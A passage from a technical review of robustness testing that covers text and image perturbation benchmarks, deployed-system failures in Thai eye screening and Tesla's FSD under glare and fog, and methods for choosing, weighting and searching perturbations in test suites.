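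Across 18 operators, the share of original tokens that survived had a correlation of 0.79 with the change in accuracy, so accuracy tended to fall less when more tokens survived. The share of new tokens had a correlation of only −0.28. This suggests that destroying the original tokens does most of the harm and adding new ones does little. The table shows five of the operators, including one the researchers used as a control.

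| Change to the question | Original tokens that survive (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing it | 52.1 | 15.3 |
| Removing articles and prepositions | 94.2 | 0.2 |
| Adding fillers such as "um" | 94.7 | 2.6 |
| Moving the question before its context | 95.7 | 1.8 |
| Replacing words with others that sound the same | 99.0 | 0.3 |

The four milder changes preserve nearly the same share of tokens, yet they lower scores by anywhere from almost nothing to 2.6 points. Which tokens disappear must matter too, since a model can usually do without "the" but not without a quantity. Counting surviving tokens can still help testers pick which new kinds of text noise to test first, and it needs only the model's tokenizer.

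An experiment with reasoning also fits the account poorly. Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 164 mathematics problems with and without written reasoning. Reasoning reduced the loss from random letter replacements from 7.3 points to nothing measurable, although these errors destroy tokens. It barely changed the loss from conversational speech, and the loss from compression grew from 27.0 to 33.5 points. A simpler explanation is that the model can usually work out a misspelled word, but compression may remove a fact that the model cannot recover.

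It is still unclear whether reasoning helps with typos in general, because keyboard errors seriously hurt GPT-5.4's performance in thinking mode in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. The two studies used different models, tasks and error rates, and both had small samples.

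## Failures observed in deployed systems

Researchers who photograph a screen or record speech on a bus choose which conditions to include, but once a system is in use, the noise depends on the room, the weather and the people handling the equipment. Detailed public records exist for two cases, Google's eye-screening software in Thailand and Tesla's driver-assistance software in the United States. Both involved familiar kinds of noise, and a central problem in each was what happened when an input was too poor for the model.

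### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the pictures away, and results took up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

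Before the field study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the algorithm with human graders on 25,326 pictures from Thailand's national screening programme. All the pictures were gradable (clear enough for a diagnosis), so the comparison could not show how often clinics would produce unclear pictures or what would happen to the patients whose pictures were unclear.

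For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. They visited the clinics over eight months in two provinces, according to Beede's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020). Google had designed the system to refuse images below a set quality. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, April 2020). Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting, and some images had blurs or dark areas.

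Accuracy figures can leave out such refusals. If a system refuses 20% of images and is correct on 95% of the rest, it gives a correct result for only 76% of all images. Refusals can also affect a larger share of patients than of images. If each patient has one picture taken of each eye, a 20% refusal rate affects 20% of patients when both pictures always fail together, and 40% when they never do.

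Human graders also reject many retinal pictures. In *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images*, which used pictures taken without drops to widen the pupil, two eye doctors judged 25.3% and 23.3% ungradable. *Validation of an Automated Screening System for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports 11.6% for ten primary care centres. The cameras and patients differed, so the comparisons are rough, but they suggest the Thai refusal rate was not extraordinary. Earlier studies put specialists' agreement on which pictures are gradable at about 0.6 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

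*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) concludes that the system could not handle low-quality images because Google had trained it on high-quality ones. But the system refused any image that fell below a threshold, so the refusals alone don't show that the model would have misread those images. Testing that would require running the model on them without the threshold and comparing its answers with specialists' diagnoses.

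The accounts of the Thailand study describe only noise that testers already knew about. ImageNet-C included defocus blur and brightness changes, and developers of retinal software knew about both problems. *Reproduction study using public data* describes a public collection of retinal photographs in which some are out of focus or badly exposed and an estimated 75% are gradable. It also notes that eye doctors had graded the quality of every image in the original study of such an algorithm. However, a test on gradable pictures gave the noise seen in Thailand no weight.

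Other failures came from the procedure around the model. Patients whose pictures the system refused had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Google's team later changed the study's rules so that eye specialists first reviewed the refused pictures and the patient's records, which avoided some unnecessary trips without changing the model. Slow internet connections also delayed results, a problem that testing the model on perturbed images would not have revealed. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

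*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger trial of the system, with 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For retinopathy that threatened sight, the system's accuracy was 94.7%, and it detected 91.4% of cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the pictures. The trial referred 31.5% of patients for eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable pictures, so that figure doesn't show how often the system refused a picture. A model can evidently match specialists in ordinary clinics while its refusals still cause trouble for patients and nurses.

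### Driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car using only cameras while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's closing report on this first stage (2026), published in March 2026, lists nine crashes, still with one death.

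NHTSA then began an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last investigative step. NHTSA's document opening the analysis (2026) lists six more incidents that may be related.

In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, Tesla's FSD system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA says these results raise concerns, but they are not a final ruling that the cars have a defect.

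Tesla started work on an improved detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

Glare, fog and dust were also known kinds of noise. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA calls such conditions "relatively common during vehicle operation". Tesla had built a system to detect poor visibility years earlier. It is not clear from the public record how much weight Tesla's tests gave to each condition. NHTSA asks for the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data, and for counts of correct, false and missed detections. Those numbers could show whether Tesla had tested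 these conditions too little or had tested them and accepted the errors.

Testing on foggy images would not be enough to show that the system handles fog safely. In the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, performance in simulated fog was a poor predictor of performance in real fog. The warning also has to come in time. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres per second, so if a detector recognises every patch of fog but does so three seconds late, the car travels 83 metres without a warning. NHTSA therefore asks for the delays between each step, from the first sight of an obscured road to its detection, the alert and the handover to the driver.

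Some of the possible failures lie in what drivers were told rather than in the camera. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA is asking why. It is also asking whether Tesla's public statements overstate what the system can do, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that visibility had become too poor for the software, or that they had to step in. The evidence so far doesn't show how many of the crashes a clearer alert would have prevented.

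In August 2026, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests in its information request letter (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation was apparently still open in early December.

### From incidents to rates and causes

One confirmed failure in a cloud of dust is enough to show that dust belongs on the list of conditions to test. Field evidence can also reveal consequences that a benchmark has no way to measure, such as a lost day's work for a patient. Failure rates are much harder to obtain. If $N_c$ is the number of crashes in condition $c$ with the software switched on, and $M_c$ is the number of miles driven that way in the same condition, the crash rate is

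$$r_c=\frac{N_c}{M_c}$$

In the Tesla investigation, $M_c$, the number of miles driven in glare, fog and dust, is unknown. Nine crashes would be 0.9 per million miles if the cars drove 10 million miles in those conditions, and 0.009 if they drove a billion. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by visibility, so even a complete answer would leave $M_c$ unknown.

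The count of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Even if nine is the complete count, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of crashes is about 4 to 17, assuming crashes happen independently.

To identify a cause, investigators need a comparison. People also crash in glare, so investigators would have to compare FSD with human drivers on similar roads in similar light to find out how much risk the software adds. That comparison could still mislead, because drivers choose when to switch FSD on. To find out whether radar would have helped, engineers would have to test otherwise identical systems with and without it in the same fog.

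The Thai study has the same limitation. Lighting, workload and other conditions varied together from clinic to clinic, so the observations can't show how many refusals the lighting alone caused. Nurses could test this in a small experiment by photographing the same patients with the room lights on and off, much as Baek and colleagues did with pictures on a screen.

Reports of more recent crashes often leave out the information needed to look for a cause. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons in its reports. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. Glare might have contributed to any or none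 of these crashes, so counting them as failures under noise would be a guess.

### What to log

An incident report usually describes what went wrong, but a log useful to testers would contain the input itself, the correct answer and some indication of how often such inputs occur.

| Item to store | Use in testing |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all inputs, including successes | estimates how common each condition is |
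| Sensor data before compression or correction | lets testers run a new model on the same input |
| Camera settings, time, place and software version | helps separate changes in conditions from changes in the model |
| Measurement of visibility or image quality from outside the model | reveals conditions that the system failed to notice |
| Refusals and alerts, with their timing | exposes failures of procedure |
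| Correct answer, or what happened next | shows whether the output was right |

Measuring conditions independently of the system matters most when the failure is a missed detection. If a car records fog only when its own software detects it, the log will omit the fog that the software missed, and those cases most need study. A separate sensor, local weather records or people reviewing a random sample of video could supply the missing data.

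Correct answers are easier to collect in medicine because specialists can review the images. In the trial by Raumviboonsuk and colleagues, regional retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure. Such checks also produce labels for later tests if the clinic keeps the refused images as well as the accepted ones.

Storing everything is often too expensive, so an operator may keep all the failures and a small part of the rest. This works if the operator records the probability $\pi_i$ of storing each input $i$. The estimated share of condition $c$ among all $N$ inputs is then

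$$\hat p_c=\frac1N\sum_{i\in\text{stored},\,c_i=c}\frac1{\pi_i}$$

Suppose a clinic takes 10,000 pictures and the system rejects 2,000. The clinic stores all the rejected pictures and a random one in 20 of the accepted ones, 2,400 in total. Specialists find blur in 900 of the rejected pictures and 15 of the stored accepted ones, or 38% of the stored pictures. But each stored accepted picture represents 20, so those 15 represent about 300 blurred pictures. The estimate for the whole clinic is therefore 900 + 300 = 1,200 blurred pictures, or 12%.

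The same figures imply that the system refused 75% of the blurred pictures and 12.5% of the sharp ones. Other faults may explain some of the difference, since a hurried nurse in a badly lit room may take pictures that are both blurred and dark. Testers can separate the effects of blur and darkness by adding each one alone to copies of the same clear pictures.

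## Choosing the perturbations for a fixed suite

A log of real inputs shows which disturbances a system meets. To turn that log into a test, testers choose perturbation families, severities and weights, and keep them the same for every model so that the scores can be compared. An adaptive search instead looks for whatever makes one particular model fail.

### Candidate families

The designer first needs a list of what can plausibly go wrong. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) collected 17 kinds of image perturbation from uses such as video surveillance, production lines and autonomous driving, then cut the list to ten. They dropped JPEG compression and quantization (rounding of pixel values) because both did little harm to an ordinary network. They also kept only one of three kinds of noise and one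 of four kinds of blur, since training on any one kind protected a network against the others in the same group.

Dropping the harmless perturbations is risky in a suite meant for many models. Laugros and colleagues judged harm using one network that sorted pictures into five broad classes. Another model, or the same one on a harder task, may be more sensitive to compression. Any estimate of average accuracy in real-world use should also include common perturbations, even harmless ones.

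Another way to build the list is to trace the input from the scene to the model and identify what can go wrong at each stage. *CrowdCC* does this for crowd counting with 23 corruptions. Rain and haze occur in the scene, blur and flare in the lens, noise and overexposure in the sensor, and compression and lost data packets in transmission. Two other groups cover clutter and hidden people. Across 26 models, blurring distant people nearly doubled the average counting error, while cast shadows raised it by 11.5%.

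Some perturbations also change the correct answer. Seven of the 23 in *CrowdCC* crop, cover or move people out of the picture, and the simulated loss of field of view removes between 12% and 80% of the heads. The benchmark therefore subtracts people who are no longer visible from the correct count, so that it doesn't penalise a model for leaving them out.

### Standard text perturbations and model rankings

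For text, a name such as "typos" is too vague to make results comparable, as the three sources of typos in the tests by Zhao and colleagues showed. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) addresses this with a free program and a catalogue of 68 named perturbations in 11 families, including spelling errors, look-alike characters, layout changes, extra characters around the prompt, and paraphrases. One entry returns the text unchanged as a control.

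The rule-based perturbations always produce the same text when the settings and random seed are the same, so two teams can run identical tests. Paraphrases and other rewrites by a language model may differ even then. The catalogue marks eight perturbations to leave out of ordinary robustness tests because they hide instructions in the text or otherwise change the task.

Tran had a language model judge whether each perturbed text still meant the same as the original. The model accepted all the layout and padding changes and 74% of the word changes. These rates come from only six source texts, and the model may be lenient, since it accepted a rewrite that turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". Testers should therefore repeat the check on their own questions.

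*Brittlebench* checks whether the original answer is still correct and the question still contains what a reader needs to find it, a criterion better suited to testing. A language model checked 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest perturbations and rejected five. Failures typically came from splitting a phrase such as "greater than" or deleting a small word that linked two quantities. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the model in 94% of cases.

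The same study shows how much the choice of perturbation can affect a comparison of models. It ranked six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after a single perturbation, and the order changed in 63% of cases. One swap anywhere among the six counts as a change, so any given pair of models may swap places less often than that.

Rank correlations better show the size of the changes. With six models, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94, and moving one model by three places gives 0.66. In prompts without worked examples, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave averages of 0.87 to 0.91, equivalent to roughly one or two swaps. Surrounding the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines gave 0.63 to 0.67. *Brittlebench* ran each condition once, so some of the changes may be due to chance variation in the models' answers.

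Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 9.4 points under the worst word-level change and 21.6 under the worst padding, so a suite limited to spelling and spacing would have missed the larger effect. Llama-3.3-70B lost 7.5 and 6.7 points respectively, so neither family of changes can replace the other in a suite.

### Perturbation sets learned from recorded pairs

Some disturbances, such as a change of lighting in a real room, are hard to write as a program. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn them from pairs of inputs, each with a clean picture $x$ and a disturbed version $\tilde x$ of it. They use a conditional variational autoencoder, which has two main parts. During training, an encoder summarises how the pair differs in a short list of numbers, $z$, and a generator $g$ tries to rebuild the disturbed picture from $z$ and the clean one. The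 tester can then apply the generator to new pictures with new values of $z$:

$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\lVert z\rVert\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

A larger radius $\varepsilon$ allows more extreme disturbances. Wong and Kolter's experiment with image corruptions used radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the recorded disturbances.

Wong and Kolter propose two checks on a learned perturbation set. The set should contain a close match to every recorded disturbance, because a worst-case test can find only what is in the set. Random draws from the set should also resemble the recorded disturbances, because an average-case test uses those draws. They prove that a set trained well enough meets both conditions. On CIFAR-10 corruptions, the average error was 0.005 for the best match in the set and 0.029 for a random draw.

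Neither check keeps unrealistic pictures out of the set. A model that fails on those would look less robust than it is, so people should inspect the pictures that cause the failures.

Wong and Kolter learned a perturbation set from 12 corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and tested networks on three other corruptions. Augmenting the training data with samples from this set gave 89.6% accuracy on those three, compared with 85.0% for training on the corrupted images themselves and 68.1% for training on clean images.

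Results with real lighting were less favourable. Wong and Kolter used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, and trained networks to label the materials in them. Training on the real photographs gave 45.2% accuracy under ordinary lighting changes, against 41.5% for training on samples from the learned set. Adversarial training on the learned set gave higher accuracy under the worst lighting, 35.4% against 27.1%, but the test lighting came from the same learned set, which favours the adversarially trained network.

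### Redundancy and the overlapping score

A long list of candidates usually contains near-duplicates. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) measures duplication by asking how much training on one corruption helps with another. The method trains three copies of a network: $m_1$ with corruption $c_1$ in its training data, $m_2$ with $c_2$, and a standard one on clean pictures only. The robustness $R^m_c$ is network $m$'s accuracy under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. The overlapping score is

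$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction compares the gain from training on the other corruption with the gain from training on the corruption itself. An invented example shows the calculation:

| Training | Robustness to noise | Robustness to blur |
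|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| With noise | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| With blur | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Training on noise raises robustness to blur by 0.15, which is 50% of the 0.30 gain from training on blur itself. Training on blur raises robustness to noise by 0.10, which is 25% of the 0.40 gain from training on noise itself. The overlapping score is the average of 0.50 and 0.25, or 0.375.

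Real scores can be much higher. Applying the formula to Laugros and colleagues' 2019 results gives 0.93 for Gaussian and speckle noise, and 0.77 for defocus and zoom blur. A suite that includes both Gaussian and speckle noise therefore tests nearly the same ability twice.

The score needs only one network per corruption plus the standard one, because the same networks are reused for every pair. Computing it for all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions with two network designs took two weeks on one graphics processor, and both designs gave very similar scores.

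If the standard network already handles a corruption well, the formula's denominator is tiny, so a small measurement error can change the score a lot. The formula also replaces negative averages with zero, so a score of zero can mean either that two corruptions are unrelated or that training on one hurts performance on the other. Yin and colleagues found the latter when they trained on Gaussian noise and tested on fog. Designers should therefore look at the separate fractions too.

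Teams that can't train networks can correlate the losses of existing models instead. *CrowdCC* did this for all 253 pairs of its corruptions, and only eight correlations reached 0.80. The highest, 0.94, was between haze and lens flare. The benchmark kept both because haze is in the air and flare arises inside the lens, so they need different remedies. If the only goal is an average score, a designer can drop one corruption from such a pair and give the other their combined weight.

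### Two corruptions that ImageNet-C did not cover

The overlapping score can also reveal gaps in a suite. If a new corruption has zero overlap with everything in the suite, good scores on the suite may not predict robustness to it. Laugros and colleagues tried candidates such as rain and image shear and found two with no overlap with any ImageNet-C type. One, called border, paints a single-shade frame 10 to 45 pixels thick around the picture. The other, called obstruction, covers a square with sides of 50 to 120 pixels. In their 224 by 224 pixel pictures, the frame hides 17 to 64% of the area and the square 5 to 29%.

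They then tested networks trained with methods that do well on ImageNet-C. The table gives error relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better. The first column averages the error on noise, blur and pixelation, the ImageNet-C types that overlap most with the others, and the second averages the error on the remaining seven.

| Training method | Noise, blur, pixelation | Other ImageNet-C types | Border | Obstruction |
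|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| Adversarial noise training | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

DeepAugment lowered the noise and blur error by 22 points but raised the obstruction error by 9. Only AugMix avoided such a loss. A developer who chose DeepAugment for its ImageNet-C score would have made the model worse at handling a finger over the lens.

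The first two columns also show that all four methods helped more with noise and blur than with the other types. Eight of the 15 ImageNet-C types belong to the first group, so this pattern raises the overall score.

### Balance between clusters

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) used the overlapping score to build a suite. They started with 40 candidate corruptions and described each one by its 40 overlapping scores. They then clustered corruptions with similar scores, adding clusters until the average correlation within them passed 0.5. This gave six clusters: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage, colour changes, and a mix of the remaining corruptions.

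In a test of the clusters on 21 models, the models' losses under two corruptions correlated at 0.67 on average when the corruptions came from the same cluster and at 0.10 when they came from different ones.

Next they drew a thousand random suites for each of several designs and measured how well the models' losses on each suite correlated with their losses on five natural test sets.

| Suite | Corruptions | Mean correlation |
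|---|---|---|
| 3 from each of 2 clusters | 6 | 0.668 |
| 2 from each of 3 clusters | 6 | 0.694 |
| 1 from each of 6 clusters | 6 | 0.716 |
| 3 from each of 4 clusters | 12 | 0.720 |
| 2 from each of 6 clusters | 12 | 0.740 |
| 3 from each of 6 clusters | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

Spreading six corruptions over more clusters helped more than adding corruptions of the same kinds. Including equal numbers from each cluster also helped. When Laugros and colleagues replaced corruptions in the 12-corruption suites so that one cluster had seven and the others had one each, the mean correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680.

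The improvement over ImageNet-C, from 0.702 to 0.748, was uneven:

| Natural test set | ImageNet-C | 3 from each of 6 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 0.565 | 0.707 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.641 | 0.725 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.857 | 0.785 |

The balanced suites were better at predicting results on drawings and difficult pictures, but ImageNet-C was better for ImageNetV2 and slightly better for ObjectNet. None of the five sets consists of photographs spoiled by noise, blur or darkness, so the comparison doesn't show that balanced suites better predict performance with a real camera.

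Laugros and colleagues also used the same five sets and the same 21 models both to derive the design rules and to make the final comparison, which probably makes the new suites look somewhat better than they are. The rules are simple and few, which limits this effect. A bigger problem is that with only 21 models, the 95% interval around a single correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0.47 to 0.89. The case for covering many clusters is reasonable, but the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

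### Severity

The designer must decide how strong each perturbation should be. Laugros and colleagues (2019) set the lower limit where an ordinary network started to lose accuracy and the upper limit where the perturbation became disturbing to people. This avoids trivial tests, but the lower limit depends on one network and excludes milder perturbations that might reduce another network's accuracy.

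Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, set severities before testing any model. They compared clean and corrupted copies of 500 pictures, using structural similarity and the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\text{pixel range}}{\text{root-mean-square error}}$$

A value of 25 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 6% of the range, and 12 decibels to about 25%. They tuned six simulated sensor faults to give about 25 decibels at the weakest level and between 11 and 13 at the strongest, and added four corruptions from the ImageNet-C files. The table shows one of their models' results on five corruptions at the strongest level. This model classifies pictures using human-readable concepts and is right on 70% of clean ones.

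| Corruption | PSNR (decibels) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 13.4 | 5 |
| Motion blur | 18.0 | 14 |
| JPEG compression | 24.7 | 24 |
| Fog | 12.2 | 28 |
| Masked patches | 11.8 | 47 |

Masked patches changed the pixels most but harmed accuracy least, while compression changed the pixels far less and halved the remaining accuracy. Matching PSNR across corruptions therefore doesn't make "level 3" equally difficult for noise and fog, though PSNR can still be used to order the levels of a single corruption.

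For a deployed system, it is usually better to set the strength of perturbations in physical units. *CrowdCC* sets low light by the exposure and video compression by the encoder's quality setting. It scales motion blur to the typical distance between neighbouring heads, because a blur of five pixels matters more when people look small. Its strongest blur is a quarter of that distance, which is 4.3 pixels in one dataset and 8.7 in another.

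The strongest level of each perturbation should leave the task possible. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out ImageNet-C's top severity because it often hides the object. People can check whether the task is still possible by classifying a sample of the perturbed images. If a real system receives images that nobody can classify, the suite should test separately whether the system rejects them.

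Testing only a few fixed severity levels can also miss failures between them. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) therefore recommends testing over a continuous range. Drawing a new severity for each picture does this without adding tests. Low severities need testing too, since mild glass blur harmed vision-language models more than strong glass blur did.

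### Weights

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 60% under noise, 70% under blur and 90% in bad weather. With equal weights, the average is 73%. If weather causes 80% of the disturbances and the other two cause 10% each, the average is

$$0.1\times60+0.1\times70+0.8\times90=85\%$$

A buyer who requires 80% would reject the model on the first figure and accept it on the second.

The operator can take the weights directly from a log if it contains a random sample of inputs, or if the operator corrects for storing some inputs more often than others. People label the disturbance in each sampled input, and each family's weight is its share of the disturbed inputs. The sample also shows how severe each disturbance usually is. If the suite has three kinds of blur but the labels don't distinguish them, the three should split the weight for blur.

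A new system has no log, so the designer has to work from a written statement of its operating conditions. The statement should give the hours of use, the lighting, the speed of moving objects, the cleaning schedule and the quality of the network connection. The designer then estimates how many inputs arrive under each condition, not just how long the condition lasts. If a building is dark for a third of the day but only 10% of its parcels arrive then, darkness affects 10% of the inputs.

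Such estimates are rough, so a range is better than a single number. In the example, suppose the designer knows only that noise and blur each cause between 10% and 40% of the disturbances and weather causes the rest. The model's average accuracy is then between 70% and 85%, with the lowest value when noise and blur are both at 40%. Because this range includes 80%, the buyer needs better information before applying an 80% threshold.

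Weights also shouldn't hide rare conditions with serious consequences. A disturbance that affects one input in a thousand hardly changes an average, so the suite needs a separate minimum score for any condition where errors are dangerous or expensive.

### Combinations

Disturbances often occur together. A camera in poor light may produce both grain and, because it needs a longer exposure, motion blur. *Brittlebench* tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with pairs of text perturbations, and some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either perturbation alone. The order also mattered, since breaking words apart and then adding typos, for example, doesn't produce the same text as adding the typos first.

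The number of tests grows quickly when perturbations are combined. Twelve families form 66 pairs, which makes 594 settings with three severities per family. A designer can reduce this number by including only pairs that occur together in the log or share a cause. For images, software should add fog first, then lens blur, then sensor noise, then compression, because that is the order in which they physically occur.

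### Withheld families

Developers who use a suite repeatedly end up tuning to it, so the designer should withhold some families of perturbations. *BIRD* (2025), a method for passing robustness from one network to another, trains the first network on ImageNet-C's 15 main corruption types and tests the second on the four extra ones. This test is easy because the extra types closely resemble the main ones.

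In 2019 experiments by Laugros and colleagues, an ordinary network kept 81% of its clean accuracy under Gaussian noise, while a network trained on speckle noise kept 97%. A network trained on nine of their ten selected perturbations, none of them random noise, kept only 83%. Withholding one member of a cluster therefore mostly tests whether robustness carries over to a similar perturbation, so the designer has to withhold a whole cluster to test the response to unfamiliar noise.

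Somebody outside the development team should keep the withheld families and run them once, after the team has chosen its model. If the team switches models because of the result, the next test needs new families. Even with these precautions, a few good results are weak evidence about noise in general. If a model passed on all 15 of 15 randomly sampled families, it could still fail on up to 18% of all families, at 95% confidence.

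### A worked example: a camera over a conveyor belt

In an invented example, a warehouse camera photographs 20,000 parcels a day and a model marks each as sound or damaged. The designer could proceed as follows.

1. List the candidates by following the picture from the scene to the model. The list might have 14 entries, including glare from plastic wrapping, motion blur, a dirty lens, low light, compression, straps across the parcel and bands caused by flickering lamps.
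2. Label a random sample of 2,000 pictures from the log. Suppose 300 are disturbed: 120 by motion blur, 90 by low light, 45 by glare, 30 by dirt and 15 by compression.
3. Train one small network per candidate and one on clean pictures. These 15 networks give overlapping scores for all 91 pairs. Group the candidates and keep at least one from each cluster that occurs in the log.
4. Set severities in physical units. If the belt moves at 1,500 millimetres per second, the exposure lasts 0.004 seconds and a millimetre covers two pixels, the blur is 1,500 × 0.004 × 2 = 12 pixels long. In low light, an exposure of 0.01 seconds makes it 30 pixels.
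5. Photograph some parcels with a clean lens and again with a dirty one. These pairs can serve as test pictures or as training data for a learned perturbation set.
6. Add the combination of low light and motion blur, using the longer exposure.
7. Withhold two clusters that are missing from the log sample, here straps and lamp bands.
8. Ask warehouse staff to classify a sample of the disturbed pictures, and correct or remove any in which the damage is no longer visible.

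The table gives invented accuracies for two models on the single disturbances, in per cent.

| | Weight from the log | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40 | 94 | 87 |
| Low light | 30 | 91 | 86 |
| Glare | 15 | 62 | 85 |
| Dirty lens | 10 | 84 | 88 |
| Compression | 5 | 95 | 96 |
| Average with equal weights | | 85.2 | 88.4 |
| Average with log weights | | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Worst family | | 62 | 85 |
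| Withheld families | | 71 | 80 |

Model A leads by 0.4 points with the log weights, but that lead is not reliable. With 45 cases of glare among 300 disturbed pictures, the true share of glare could easily be from 11% to 19%. At 19%, with the other shares reduced in proportion, B leads with 86.9% to A's 86.2%.

The models' errors also fall on different parcels. About 450 parcels a day have glare, and A misjudges 171 of them while B misjudges about 68. If one customer wraps everything in plastic, most of A's extra errors will fall on that customer's parcels. B is probably the better choice because it scores higher on the worst family and on the withheld families.

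The designer should publish the whole table, including the accuracy at each severity and for the combination, and state where the weights came from. The designer should also report the number of settings tried alongside the worst score.

Each average also needs a confidence interval. One way to get it is to resample the original pictures with replacement, keeping all the disturbed copies of each picture together, then resample the log labels in the same way and recalculate the average. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the interval. It reflects random variation in the choice of pictures and in the weights, but not disturbances missing from the suite, so the results on withheld families should appear next to it.

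## Searching for perturbations that make a model fail

On a fixed suite, a model might pass with a blur of 12 pixels and with one of 30, yet fail at 20 pixels in slightly dim light. Adaptive testing looks for such gaps by using each result to choose the next test:

1. Choose the settings of a perturbation, such as blur length, brightness and compression.
2. Apply the perturbation to an input and run the model.
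3. Score how close the model came to failing.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next settings, and repeat until the model fails or the budget runs out.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals for such testing: finding any failure, finding the most probable failure, and estimating how often failures occur. A method that works well for one goal can be useless for another.

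The loop works best when the score is graded. If a classifier reports probabilities, the tester can take the probability of the right label and subtract the highest probability of any wrong label. A result of 0.6 is a comfortable pass, 0.05 is nearly a failure, and anything below zero is a failure. If the score is only "right" or "wrong", the tester can't tell which passes are close to failing, so the search has little to guide it. Testers can also use graded scores to estimate a model's gradients from queries.

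### Random search

Random search leaves out the fourth step. The tester draws settings at random from a stated range and runs the model on each. This needs only a way to generate perturbations and check answers, and many tests can run at once. If the draws follow the deployment distribution, the share of failures also directly estimates the failure rate in deployment.

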